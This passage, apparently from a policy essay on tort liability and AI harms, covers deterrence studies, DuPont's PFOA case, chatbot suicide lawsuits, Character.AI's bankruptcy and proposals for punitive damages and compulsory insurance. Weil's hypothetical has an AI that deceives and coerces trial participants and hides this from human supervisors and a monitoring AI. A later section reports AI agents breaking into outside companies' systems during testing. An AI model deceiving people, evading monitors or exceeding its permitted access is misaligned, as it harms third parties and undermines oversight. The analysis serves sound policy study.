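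Allowing each state to have its own trend, however, removed most of the effects. This check matters because accidental deaths may already have been falling faster in some of the states that passed reforms. The estimate for caps shrank to about 2 per cent and was only weakly significant.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, included those trends from the start. Under this rule, a victim can collect the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, however small its share of the blame. Most states have limited the rule. Carvell and colleagues estimated that if every state limited it, about 1,400 fewer people would die each year, most of them elderly. The estimated reduction in deaths grew to 4.6 per cent once a reform was more than five years old.

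This looks like another case of less liability producing more safety, but the researchers interpret it differently. In their view, before the reform a victim could sue the richest party and ignore the rest. Afterwards, the rich party had a reason to bring the others into court, so people who had seldom been sued became more careful. This could matter for AI products that combine a developer's model with another company's app, because a rule that sends every claim to the developer might make the app company careless.

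The two groups agree that deaths rose when states let courts deduct a victim's insurance payouts from the damages, as deterrence theory predicts, because the wrongdoer then pays less and sometimes nothing. In Rubin and Shepherd's data, the effect of requiring the deduction remained after the check for state trends, but Carvell and colleagues found that it faded after four or five years. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd 2006) found that the same reform was associated with fewer deaths in traffic accidents, although the reforms as a whole were associated with about 7,500 more. It is hard to see why one rule would make people more careful on the road and less careful everywhere else, so some of these estimates are probably noise.

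### Asking people what they would do

An experiment avoids the problem that states differ in many ways. In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012) asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they were to do various risky things, such as lending a boat to guests without life jackets. They randomly divided the students into four groups. They told one group that there would be no legal consequences, another that they might have to pay a criminal fine, and a third that an injured person might sue them, and told the fourth nothing about the law. The prospect of a fine made students less willing to take the risk, but the prospect of a lawsuit made little or no difference.

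The wording may explain part of this, because the students who might face a lawsuit also read that there were no "laws or rules against" the activity. John Goldberg, a law professor, objected in Jotwell that this describes a fee for permitted conduct, whereas negligence law treats carelessness as a wrong. People may respond differently to a fee than to being held responsible for a wrong.

*Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) reports another set of experiments, in which more than 200 people faced real incentives, and finds that shared liability could encourage them to cause harm together. But neither set of experiments tested companies, which have lawyers to estimate what a lawsuit would cost.

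van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, examined earlier reviews of the evidence on malpractice, car accidents, defective products, pollution and workplace injuries. They concluded that it did not establish whether liability deters harm in any of these fields. The only exception they found was the liability of company directors to shareholders.

### How far AI developers resemble doctors

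Frontier developers differ from doctors in ways that should make them more responsive to liability. Doctors make thousands of separate decisions, often in a hurry, and cannot recalculate their legal risk before each one. A developer makes a few design choices that affect millions of people, and it has time to ask its lawyers about them. A flaw in a widely used model can also produce hundreds of similar claims, whereas a doctor's mistake usually injures one patient.

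Following industry custom also protects developers less than it protects doctors. Courts consider what other developers do, but a jury can decide that the whole industry was careless, which is much harder to argue about the medical profession. Frakes and Jena's results suggest that a clear new duty would change developers' behavior more than a modest increase in damages would. For example, every developer would know what to change after a ruling that a chatbot company must check its users' ages, but might not after a larger verdict based on a dozen alleged defects.

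However, doctors see their patients and face the same professional norms whatever the law says, while an engineer who adjusts a model's tone may never learn who was harmed. AI developers may therefore depend more on outside pressure to notice harm.

### Liability and new products

Medical implants provide the best-known evidence that liability can discourage innovation. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon supplied by DuPont. Many of the implants failed, and after Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont. DuPont and other large suppliers responded by refusing to sell materials for permanent implants, because they earned very little from that market and could lose a great deal in court.

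The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. After 1990, implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. The companies that supplied implant makers with polymers did not measurably reduce their own inventions in polymers. These suppliers could sell their materials elsewhere, so most of the damage fell on the implant makers that depended on them. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting such suppliers from liability.

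A developer that sells access to its model could behave in the same way. If a start-up's therapy app brings the developer $50,000 a year and one death could cost it millions, it may forbid that use. It is much less likely to withdraw its own chatbot, because that is how it makes its money. Liability may therefore reduce the variety of AI products more than it restrains the largest ones. Fewer patents don't necessarily mean that patients were worse off, since some of the missing implants might have been as bad as Vitek's.

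Galasso and Luo found in another study that liability can instead encourage invention. When states limited doctors' liability, inventors patented fewer medical devices, presumably because doctors had less reason to want equipment that would help them avoid lawsuits. By the same logic, companies that fear lawsuits over AI could create a market for better monitoring and age checks.

### DuPont's incinerator

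The most detailed study of how a company might weigh harm against the cost of lawsuits also concerns Teflon. From 1951, DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1984, it learned that the chemical had reached the drinking water of nearby towns. Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using it, incinerate the waste, or carry on. They carried on, and more than doubled production.

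Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents to reconstruct the costs of that choice. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. To compare this with costs many years away, they converted everything into its value in 1984, using an interest rate of 9.8 per cent, or 5.6 per cent after expected inflation. If the incinerator ran indefinitely, it would cost about

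$1 million + $1 million ÷ 0.056 ≈ $19 million.

They estimated the harm at $369 million, a deliberately low figure that covered only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts. Installing the incinerator was clearly the right choice for society.

DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion, but most of it decades later. This is roughly what the main payments were worth in 1984:

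| Payment | Year | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement with residents, including medical monitoring and a health study | 2005 | $457 million | $64 million |
| Settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency | 2005 | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| Settlement of about 3,500 injury suits | 2017 | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. The incinerator was worth buying only if the chance of having to pay was high enough that

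chance × $100 million > $19 million,

which means above 19 per cent. An executive who thought only of shareholders, and put the chance at one in ten, would have kept polluting even with perfect knowledge of the bill.

Delay accounts for much of this. A $1 billion payment due in five years would have been worth $627 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have paid for itself at a 3 per cent chance of being caught. Due in 33 years, the same payment would have been worth only $46 million, and the chance would have had to exceed 41 per cent. (Shapira and Zingales also write that $1 billion in 2017 equals $100 million in 1984, but about two-thirds of their $100 million comes from the payments of 2005, which lost less value because they came twelve years earlier.)

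More recent payments hardly change the calculation. In 2023, DuPont and two companies it had spun off agreed to pay American water suppliers $1.185 billion over related chemicals. Discounted to 1984, that is about $31 million. Adding all of it would lower the break-even chance only to about 15 per cent.

Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's chance of being caught was below 19 per cent, because several unlikely things had to happen. The farmers who first sued found their lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. He normally defended chemical companies, and his firm paid him a salary during a fight of almost twenty years. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic chemical to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team used settlement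 money to pay about 65,000 residents $400 each to take part in a health study. If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would happen only 6 per cent of the time.

That argument is weaker than the rest of the study. Almost any history looks improbable if you list its steps afterwards, and another lawyer might have reached a similar result by another route. DuPont's staff also called the chemical the company's "number one legal issue", which suggests they took the threat seriously. A memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that the chemical was not a health hazard at low levels. Some executives may have believed this, though the memo left out important evidence. Shapira and Zingales show that polluting could have been the profitable choice in 1984, but they do not claim that the executives did this calculation.

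The break-even chance also depends on the interest rate, which was unusually high in 1984. With a rate of 5 per cent and inflation of 2 per cent, DuPont's payments would have been worth about $304 million and the incinerator would have cost about $34 million, so the break-even chance would have been 11 per cent. However, a developer that badly needs cash to keep up with its rivals may value money today far more than money later. If it discounts at 30 per cent a year, delaying a verdict for five years cuts the verdict's present cost by almost three-quarters.

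DuPont also made itself less likely to be caught. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Ramakrishnan worries that AI developers have the same incentive to avoid research.

The most important difference here between chatbot deaths and chemical pollution is how soon the company pays. Garcia sued eight months after her son died, and the companies agreed to settle about fifteen months later. At DuPont's interest rate, a two-year delay reduces the present value of a payment by only 17 per cent. The victims' families could also read the conversations, whereas the residents of West Virginia had never heard of PFOA. DuPont is a better guide to AI harms that develop slowly and victims cannot trace, such as a gradual loss of skills among children who let a chatbot do their schoolwork.

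Courts could remove much of the advantage of delay by adding realistic interest to damages from the date of the harm, and Shapira and Zingales propose changing the interest rules for this reason. The statistical evidence does not support their proposal, since Rubin and Shepherd found that limits on such interest were associated with almost 5 per cent fewer accidental deaths. But that estimate was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for state trends, and the arithmetic for a case like DuPont's is much more convincing.

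### What a payment means to a very large company

Anthropic's settlement with authors shows how quickly a painful payment can become a minor one. The $1.5 billion exceeded the company's revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when it agreed to the deal. According to a securities filing, its revenue in the same quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The settlement then equalled about eight days of revenue. (Revenue overstates what the company could spare, since it made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter.)

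For deterrence, though, the size of the company matters less than what it saved by causing the harm. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Buying that many at $30 each would have cost about $210 million, roughly a seventh of the settlement. A developer that expects even a one in six chance of such a settlement should buy the books, whether its revenue is $1 billion or $100 billion. This calculation leaves out the time and labour of scanning, which a company in a hurry might pay a lot to avoid.

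The verdict for Kaley G.M. looks tiny next to Meta's revenue. Meta took in $164.5 billion in 2024, or almost $19 million an hour, so its $4.2 million share of the damages equals about 13 minutes of revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) says the award would barely register on the companies' balance sheets, but that thousands of similar suits were waiting.

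If Meta lost 3,000 of those cases and paid $4.2 million in each, it would owe $12.6 billion, or about four weeks of its 2024 revenue. That is very unlikely. Matthew Schettenhelm, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks Kaley's case was probably exceptionally strong, since her side's lawyers could choose from thousands. If one plaintiff in four won, and Meta paid the winners a third as much on average, it would owe about $1 billion, or a little over two days of revenue.

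The courts also could not hold 3,000 trials. At six weeks each, they would keep one courtroom busy for almost 350 years. Most of the plaintiffs will settle, lose or give up, and what they get will depend on a handful of verdicts.

Changing its product could cost Meta more than paying damages. The plaintiffs' lawyers want it to alter features that keep people scrolling, and Meta makes money by showing them ads as they scroll. A change that cut its revenue by 1 per cent would cost it about $1.6 billion a year, as much as 390 verdicts like Kaley's. (This treats lost revenue as lost profit, which is roughly right for advertising.) A company that cared only about money would keep the features unless changing them prevented at least that many verdicts each year. A chatbot company that lives on subscriptions has less to lose from such a change, because long conversations use computing power and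 bring in no extra fee.

### What changed after the chatbot suits

AI companies introduced safeguards soon after families sued them. Journalists, legislators and regulators were usually pressuring the companies at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

| Date | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds a suicide-hotline message and tighter content limits for minors | Garcia sues |
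| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT | The Raines sue (26 August), the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry (11 September), parents testify in the Senate (16 September) |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s takes full effect | More families sue (September), the same federal inquiry, California enacts SB 243 (13 October), senators propose banning AI companions for minors (28 October) |
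| 8 April 2026 | OpenAI suspends an alleged stalker's account | The woman he allegedly harassed prepares to sue (she files on 9 April) |

OpenAI's parental controls are the strongest evidence that a private suit helped. They let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would introduce the controls, and a week later it gave a timetable. Both announcements came before the federal inquiry and the Senate hearing, so neither can have prompted the decision, though they may have hurried the launch.

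But OpenAI did not have time to learn anything about its legal risk that week, since no judge had ruled on the complaint. The suit probably influenced the company mainly through news coverage of Adam Raine's conversations, which was intense from the first day. In that sense the lawsuit and the coverage were one cause, because the complaint gave reporters a documented story to quote.

Meta's chatbots help to separate the effect of a lawsuit from that of public pressure. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that a leaked Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an investigation the next day. By the end of the month, Meta said it was training the chatbots to avoid romantic talk with teenagers and to stop discussing suicide and self-harm with them. Meta faced many suits over Instagram at the time, but no prominent one like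 the Raines' over its chatbots. The leak and the senator's investigation produced a similar change about as quickly as the Raines' suit did.

It is harder to tell whether lawsuits led Character.AI to ban teenagers from talking to its characters. Garcia had been suing for a year by then, and the company's earlier, much milder responses had still allowed those conversations. The ban came one day after senators proposed making it compulsory. In its announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators, but this is weak evidence against the lawsuits' influence, because a defendant is unlikely to credit the families suing it. The company also had relatively little business to lose, because fewer than one in ten users gave their age as under 18, according to its chief executive.

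My best reading of this record is that the suits led companies to add safeguards sooner, and that the prospect of legislation helped make those safeguards stricter.

The April 2026 order is the only change on the list that a court imposed. According to Bloomberg Government, the woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated her former boyfriend's account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day. She also says she reported the abuse to OpenAI and it took no action. Police arrested him in January 2026 over bomb threats and an assault, but a court found him unfit to stand trial, and he later left a mental health facility.

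OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The plaintiff sued the next day. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. The order meant that OpenAI could no longer choose to reverse the suspension, as it had allegedly done before.

No regulator or legislator was involved in that order, and the woman did not have to prove her whole case or wait for a jury. But the order covered only one man's account for a little over three weeks, and locking an account does not by itself stop someone from opening another, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

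## Harm too large to pay for, and the case for and against liability as a backstop

The companies in the earlier examples could pay whatever a court ordered. But some harms that AI researchers worry about, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, could cost more than a developer owns. A firm that cannot pay the full damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a firm will take too little care, because it cannot lose more than it has.

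### A trillion-dollar harm and a $50 billion firm

Suppose that a developer's work carries a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

If the developer can pay only $50 billion, it expects to pay at most

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year.

Suppose the developer could buy a safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk. The safeguard would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million a year but the developer's by only $25 million, so the developer would turn it down. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probability. Larger damages would not help, because a firm that cannot pay $1 trillion cannot pay $2 trillion either. A firm would buy the safeguard only if it had more to lose.

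| Most the developer can pay | Expected liability per year | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $200 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million | No |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million | No |
| $400 billion | $400 million | $200 million | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |

The table assumes strict liability, but Shavell found that a negligence rule works better when firms have limited means. Under that rule, a developer that installs the safeguard has taken due care and owes nothing, so it saves its whole expected liability instead of half, and it breaks even at $200 billion. This advantage depends on a court being able to tell that due care required the safeguard.

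Some real developers have more than $50 billion to lose. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, which on paper is enough to make the safeguard worth buying under either rule. But even if nobody sued, much of that value would probably disappear after a trillion-dollar catastrophe because customers would leave and governments would step in. The threat of a lawsuit adds to the owners' incentive to buy the safeguard only by putting the remaining value at risk.

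A rich company can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns little. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied American factories after a 1998 Supreme Court decision made it harder, in some parts of the country, to hold a parent company responsible for a subsidiary's pollution. They found that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent, apparently because they spent less on controlling pollution. This is fairly direct evidence, from firms rather than doctors or law students, that companies take less care when someone else bears the loss.

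### Harm that nobody can sue over

Even a developer with unlimited money might never pay for a catastrophe, because someone has to survive it, trace it and sue.

Lawsuits normally follow an injury. A court can order a company to stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt, but the plaintiff usually has to show that harm is likely, and a 0.1 per cent chance is far too low. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They lost, and an appeals court held in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm gave them no right to sue. Their fear was unfounded, but the same rule would apply to a plaintiff with a better argument about AI.

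Tracing the harm may be just as hard. If an AI model helps someone build a virus, investigators may never find out which model it was, or whether one was involved. If they had a one in ten chance of proving a particular developer's role, the safeguard would save that developer $2.5 million a year instead of $25 million. A catastrophe that left no working courts would be the worst outcome, but it would add nothing to the developer's expected liability.

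Judges might also reduce the amount a developer has to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. They add that tort law deals poorly with damage to elections or public information, which may leave no one with a physical injury or damaged property.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

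A company can run out of money without causing a catastrophe. Character Technologies, the first AI company that a bereaved family sued over a chatbot, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media found in the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

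The five families who had agreed to settle in January, including Megan Garcia's, seem to have been fairly well placed, because Google and Character Technologies' two founders were also parties to the settlements (KEYT). The families therefore may not have been relying on a failing start-up for their money. But the paperwork took much longer than the 90 days the judge had allowed. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the settlement and dismissal of Garcia's case to October, the month of the bankruptcy. If Character Technologies still owed a family money when it filed, that family became one of its creditors. Bankruptcy law can also force some creditors to return payments they received in the 90 days before a filing. The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether either problem arose.

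Anyone who had not settled is in a worse position. In January 2026 the parties to a Texas case expected their deal to resolve similar suits globally, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). That may not have happened, since The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) still lists private suits over suicide and self-harm among Character.ai's troubles that December. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses private lawsuits against the company, and the plaintiffs must wait for a share of whatever remains after secured lenders and the bankruptcy lawyers are paid.

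There may be little money for claimants to share. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued Smirks and Pangs Acquisition's winning bid for its app at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney bid another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Together, the bids would bring in about $45 million in cash, enough to cover seven verdicts the size of Kaley G.M.'s against Meta and Google if the company had no other debts.

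Under the company's court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the assets are for sale free and clear of all claims, to the extent the law allows. The buyer wanted more explicit protection. Its November contract, which predates its raised bid, required a court finding that it was not liable for users' interactions with the app before the sale (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). If the judge makes that finding, a family whose child was injured in 2025 could claim against what remains of the old company, and perhaps against Google, but not against the app's new owner.

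The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, so the treatment of the remaining injury claims was still undecided, and the filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed in October did not address it. A sale of this kind does not always end such claims. General Motors sold its business free and clear in its 2009 bankruptcy, but in 2016 an appeals court let people harmed by a hidden ignition defect sue the new company because the old one had not given them proper notice. A family that has not yet connected a child's death with a chatbot might later argue that it did not get proper notice either.

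The bankruptcy could also undo some of what the earlier suits achieved. According to Rijo, the buyer did not commit in that contract to follow any safety or privacy rules after the sale. The auction announcement describes the buyer as committed to high safety standards, and the company will not transfer the accounts of users under 18. But a promise in an announcement is much harder to enforce than a contract or a court order.

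A start-up's investors can leave with large profits before injuries reach court. When Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, the company had just received $2.7 billion from Google, and much of that reportedly went to buying out its investors. Creditors can sometimes reverse such payments if these left the company unable to pay its debts, but this is hard to prove before anyone knows what the debts will be.

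### Choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), published two years before his article on judgment-proof firms, sets out four criteria for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when firms know more about their risks than a regulator does, and when running a regulator would cost more than holding the occasional trial. Regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm they cause, and when they would often escape being sued.

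| Criterion | Death linked to a chatbot | Trillion-dollar catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The developer | The developer, though it may not know much |
| Ability to pay | Good for a frontier developer, poor for a start-up | Poor for nearly all |
| Chance of a suit | Uncertain, but the family may find a transcript | Low if nobody can trace the cause |
| Cost of running the system | Lower for courts, which act only after an injury | Minor beside the harm in either system |

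On these criteria, liability is reasonably well suited to chatbot deaths, while catastrophes call for regulation. The developer's better knowledge is the strongest argument for liability, but it is of little use for catastrophes, because a developer that does not expect to pay has no financial reason to act on what it knows.

In another article that year, Shavell showed that it is often best for a government to both require a minimum standard and hold firms liable for harm. The regulator can then set a fairly modest standard, and the prospect of lawsuits pushes firms that pose unusual risks to do more.

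Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI. If forced to choose between regulation and tort law, they would pick regulation, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards. Among other reasons, they argue that many judges in fifty states are harder to lobby than one agency, and that courts judge conduct after the event, so nobody has to update a rulebook each time the technology changes.

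They also describe a problem that Shavell's criteria leave out. How strongly liability deters a company depends on the company's own estimate of the risk, so the company that most underestimates the danger of a model will be the most eager to release it. Suppose five developers could build the same model, and the true yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent. If their estimates range from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the developer with the lowest estimate expects a liability of $5 million a year, when the true risk implies $50 million, and goes ahead first. A regulator's rule would bind that developer whatever it believed about the risk.

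As a stopgap, liability works worst against the harms that make these writers want regulation. Until Congress acts, lawsuits can press a developer to add age checks or secure its test systems, but they give it little reason to spend $200 million a year on preventing a pandemic.

Dean Ball, the policy writer who proposed licensed private regulators, thinks tort law is altogether ill-suited to frontier development because juries would set standards case by case, after the fact, for a general-purpose technology whose makers cannot foresee most of its uses. Unpredictable verdicts can drive suppliers out of a market, as happened with medical implants. But Ball's objection is stronger for misuse by customers than for a developer's own conduct, such as letting a model escape during testing, and his proposal would keep developers liable for their own conduct.

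Ball's suggestion of protecting developers only from claims below a threshold such as $500 million runs into the judgment-proof problem. It would remove liability for harms a developer can easily pay for and keep it for harms the developer may be unable to pay for. Liability would still be a real threat for claims between $500 million and the limit of the developer's resources. That range is very wide for a company the size of Google but would not exist for one like Character Technologies.

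### Weil's case for liability

In contrast to Ball, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability should be the main way to make frontier developers bear the risks they impose on others. Economists would usually tax such risks. A tax suits carbon emissions because a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, but nobody can say in advance how much risk a particular training run adds. Harm from AI may also be easier to trace to a company than harm from a warmer climate. Weil therefore prefers to charge developers after their systems cause harm.

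Weil wants developers to be held strictly liable. Under negligence, a developer has to adopt the precautions experts already recognise. But nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so Weil thinks developers also need a reason to invent new precautions, which strict liability gives them. Regulators can't easily provide that reason, because they can only write rules about methods that exist.

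Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage useful AI, since a developer pays for the harm it causes but does not collect all the benefits. Weil replies that governments can subsidise the benefits through grants or prizes, and should do that rather than let companies injure people for free. This seems right in principle, but the subsidies may not go to the company that liability discourages.

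In arguing for liability, Weil also accepts that the courts may adapt too slowly, and wants legislators to write the new rules rather than leave AI to judges.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster.

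In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average:

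0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages. The developer could pay that, although it could not have paid for the catastrophe.

The $2 billion award is right only if the near miss was sure to happen and reach a court. Suppose a system this risky produces a provable near miss one time in ten. The developer then expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion. If a near miss comes to court one time in a hundred, the award would have to be $200 billion, and the $50 billion developer is judgment-proof again. Weil acknowledges that the method fails if such warnings are rare, and that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones.

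The Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times compensation, far above the single-digit ratios that *State Farm v. Campbell* usually allows. At 9 to 1, the participants could collect at most $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5 per cent of the risk.

Courts have sometimes allowed more. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. That ruling gives Weil only limited support, because the Court explained in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that the potential harm that counted was harm to the plaintiff. It also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. A catastrophe would mostly kill people outside the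 case, and in Weil's example it has not happened. A jury could still treat the danger to others as evidence of how badly the company behaved, which might justify a high single-digit ratio but hardly 200 to 1.

Weil recognises that judges are reluctant to approve large multiples. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, as Weil proposes, but they cannot remove the limit on multiples that the Supreme Court has found in the Constitution. A legislature could create a fine, collected by the government, for exposing the public to catastrophic risk. Fines have their own constitutional limit, but courts compare them with the gravity of the offence rather than with one victim's loss. This would keep much of Weil's idea, though the government would be the plaintiff.

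A jury would also have to choose the probability. If it chose 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and experts on AI risk disagree by much more than a factor of ten. Weil replies that every policy for reducing the risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. This is a good answer to the claim that regulators can avoid the problem. But a regulator can require a security measure based on a rough judgment that it is worth the cost, while a jury's estimate directly determines how much the developer must pay.

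Finally, the method works only if someone has been injured. If the monitoring system in Weil's example had caught the deception before anyone took the drug, the evidence about the risk would have been almost as good, but nobody could have sued. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that federal courts do not award damages for a mere risk of future harm.

### After the break-ins of 2026

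In the summer of 2026, AI agents that several frontier developers were testing got into the computer systems of outside companies. These incidents are close to the cases Weil has in mind, because the direct damage was limited and the agents had gone beyond what their developers intended. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar hypothetical case, in which a computer worm written during a capability test escapes and damages machines around the world. They thought existing law could make the developer liable for failing to contain the worm.

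As of early December 2026, none of the companies whose systems the agents entered seems to have sued. California has sued OpenAI over one of the break-ins, but a state can sue without having lost money itself.

The simplest explanation is that suing would cost more than a victim could recover. Suppose a break-in costs a company $300,000 in investigation and repairs, and suing would cost $2 million. Even if the company were certain to win, it would lose $1.7 million by suing. (These figures are invented because the victims' losses are mostly not public.) Negligence law also gives only narrow protection against purely financial loss, and the federal hacking statute is hard to apply when no person meant to break in.

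Some victims will have other reasons not to sue. A technology company may buy or host the developer's models, or hope to work with the developer. Discovery would let the developer's lawyers examine the victim's own security failures. The developer can also apologise, pay for the repairs and help fix the weakness without being sued. Victims who decide not to sue can still change their minds, since they usually have at least two years to file such claims.

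Weil's proposal would give these companies a reason to sue. Even with punitive damages limited to nine times the loss, the $300,000 loss would become a $3 million claim, enough to cover the cost of the case if the company was fairly sure of winning. If a jury thought the break-in showed a 0.01 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, the full award would be $100 million, but an appeals court would probably not uphold an award more than 300 times the loss.

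A cyber insurer might be more willing to sue than a single victim. An insurer that pays for a customer's losses can usually sue whoever caused them, and it would benefit from a precedent because it has thousands of other customers whom another AI agent might attack.

### Making developers buy insurance

Insurers could also discipline developers directly. Weil wants legislators to require liability insurance in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if it found an insurer or persuaded investors to put up the required amount instead. This would give someone more cautious than the developer a say in the release, and the developer would pay for the risk every year, not only after a disaster.

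In the trillion-dollar example, an insurer that covered the whole loss would have to charge at least $1 billion a year. If it cut the premium by $500 million for a developer with the safeguard, the developer would spend the $200 million to install the safeguard. But the insurance would have to be compulsory. The developer would not buy it voluntarily, because without it the same risk costs the developer $50 million a year. Shavell drew the same conclusion about judgment-proof firms in general.

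The best evidence that compulsory cover works comes from small polluters. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks, whose owners have to show they can pay for leaks. When Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for clean-ups, owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) estimates that leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. Judson Boomhower, in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), found that once Texas made small oil and gas producers post a bond, they did less environmental damage and some of the worst left the business.

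Those insurers could learn from thousands of similar tanks which ones leak and what a leak costs. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually insist on a cap on coverage, may be unable to insure these risks at all, and often monitor their customers less closely than supporters of insurance claim.

Insurers also could not cover a trillion-dollar policy. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2025, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too. A more realistic requirement might add $20 billion of cover to the $50 billion the developer can pay. The safeguard would then save the developer $35 million a year instead of $25 million, still far below $200 million. Compulsory insurance would help much more with a start-up that owns $50 million and could cause $500 million of harm.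 If Character Technologies had been required to have such a policy, injured families would have had a solvent insurer to claim against.

Many insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. In October 2025, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which would pay for at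 most 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion loss.

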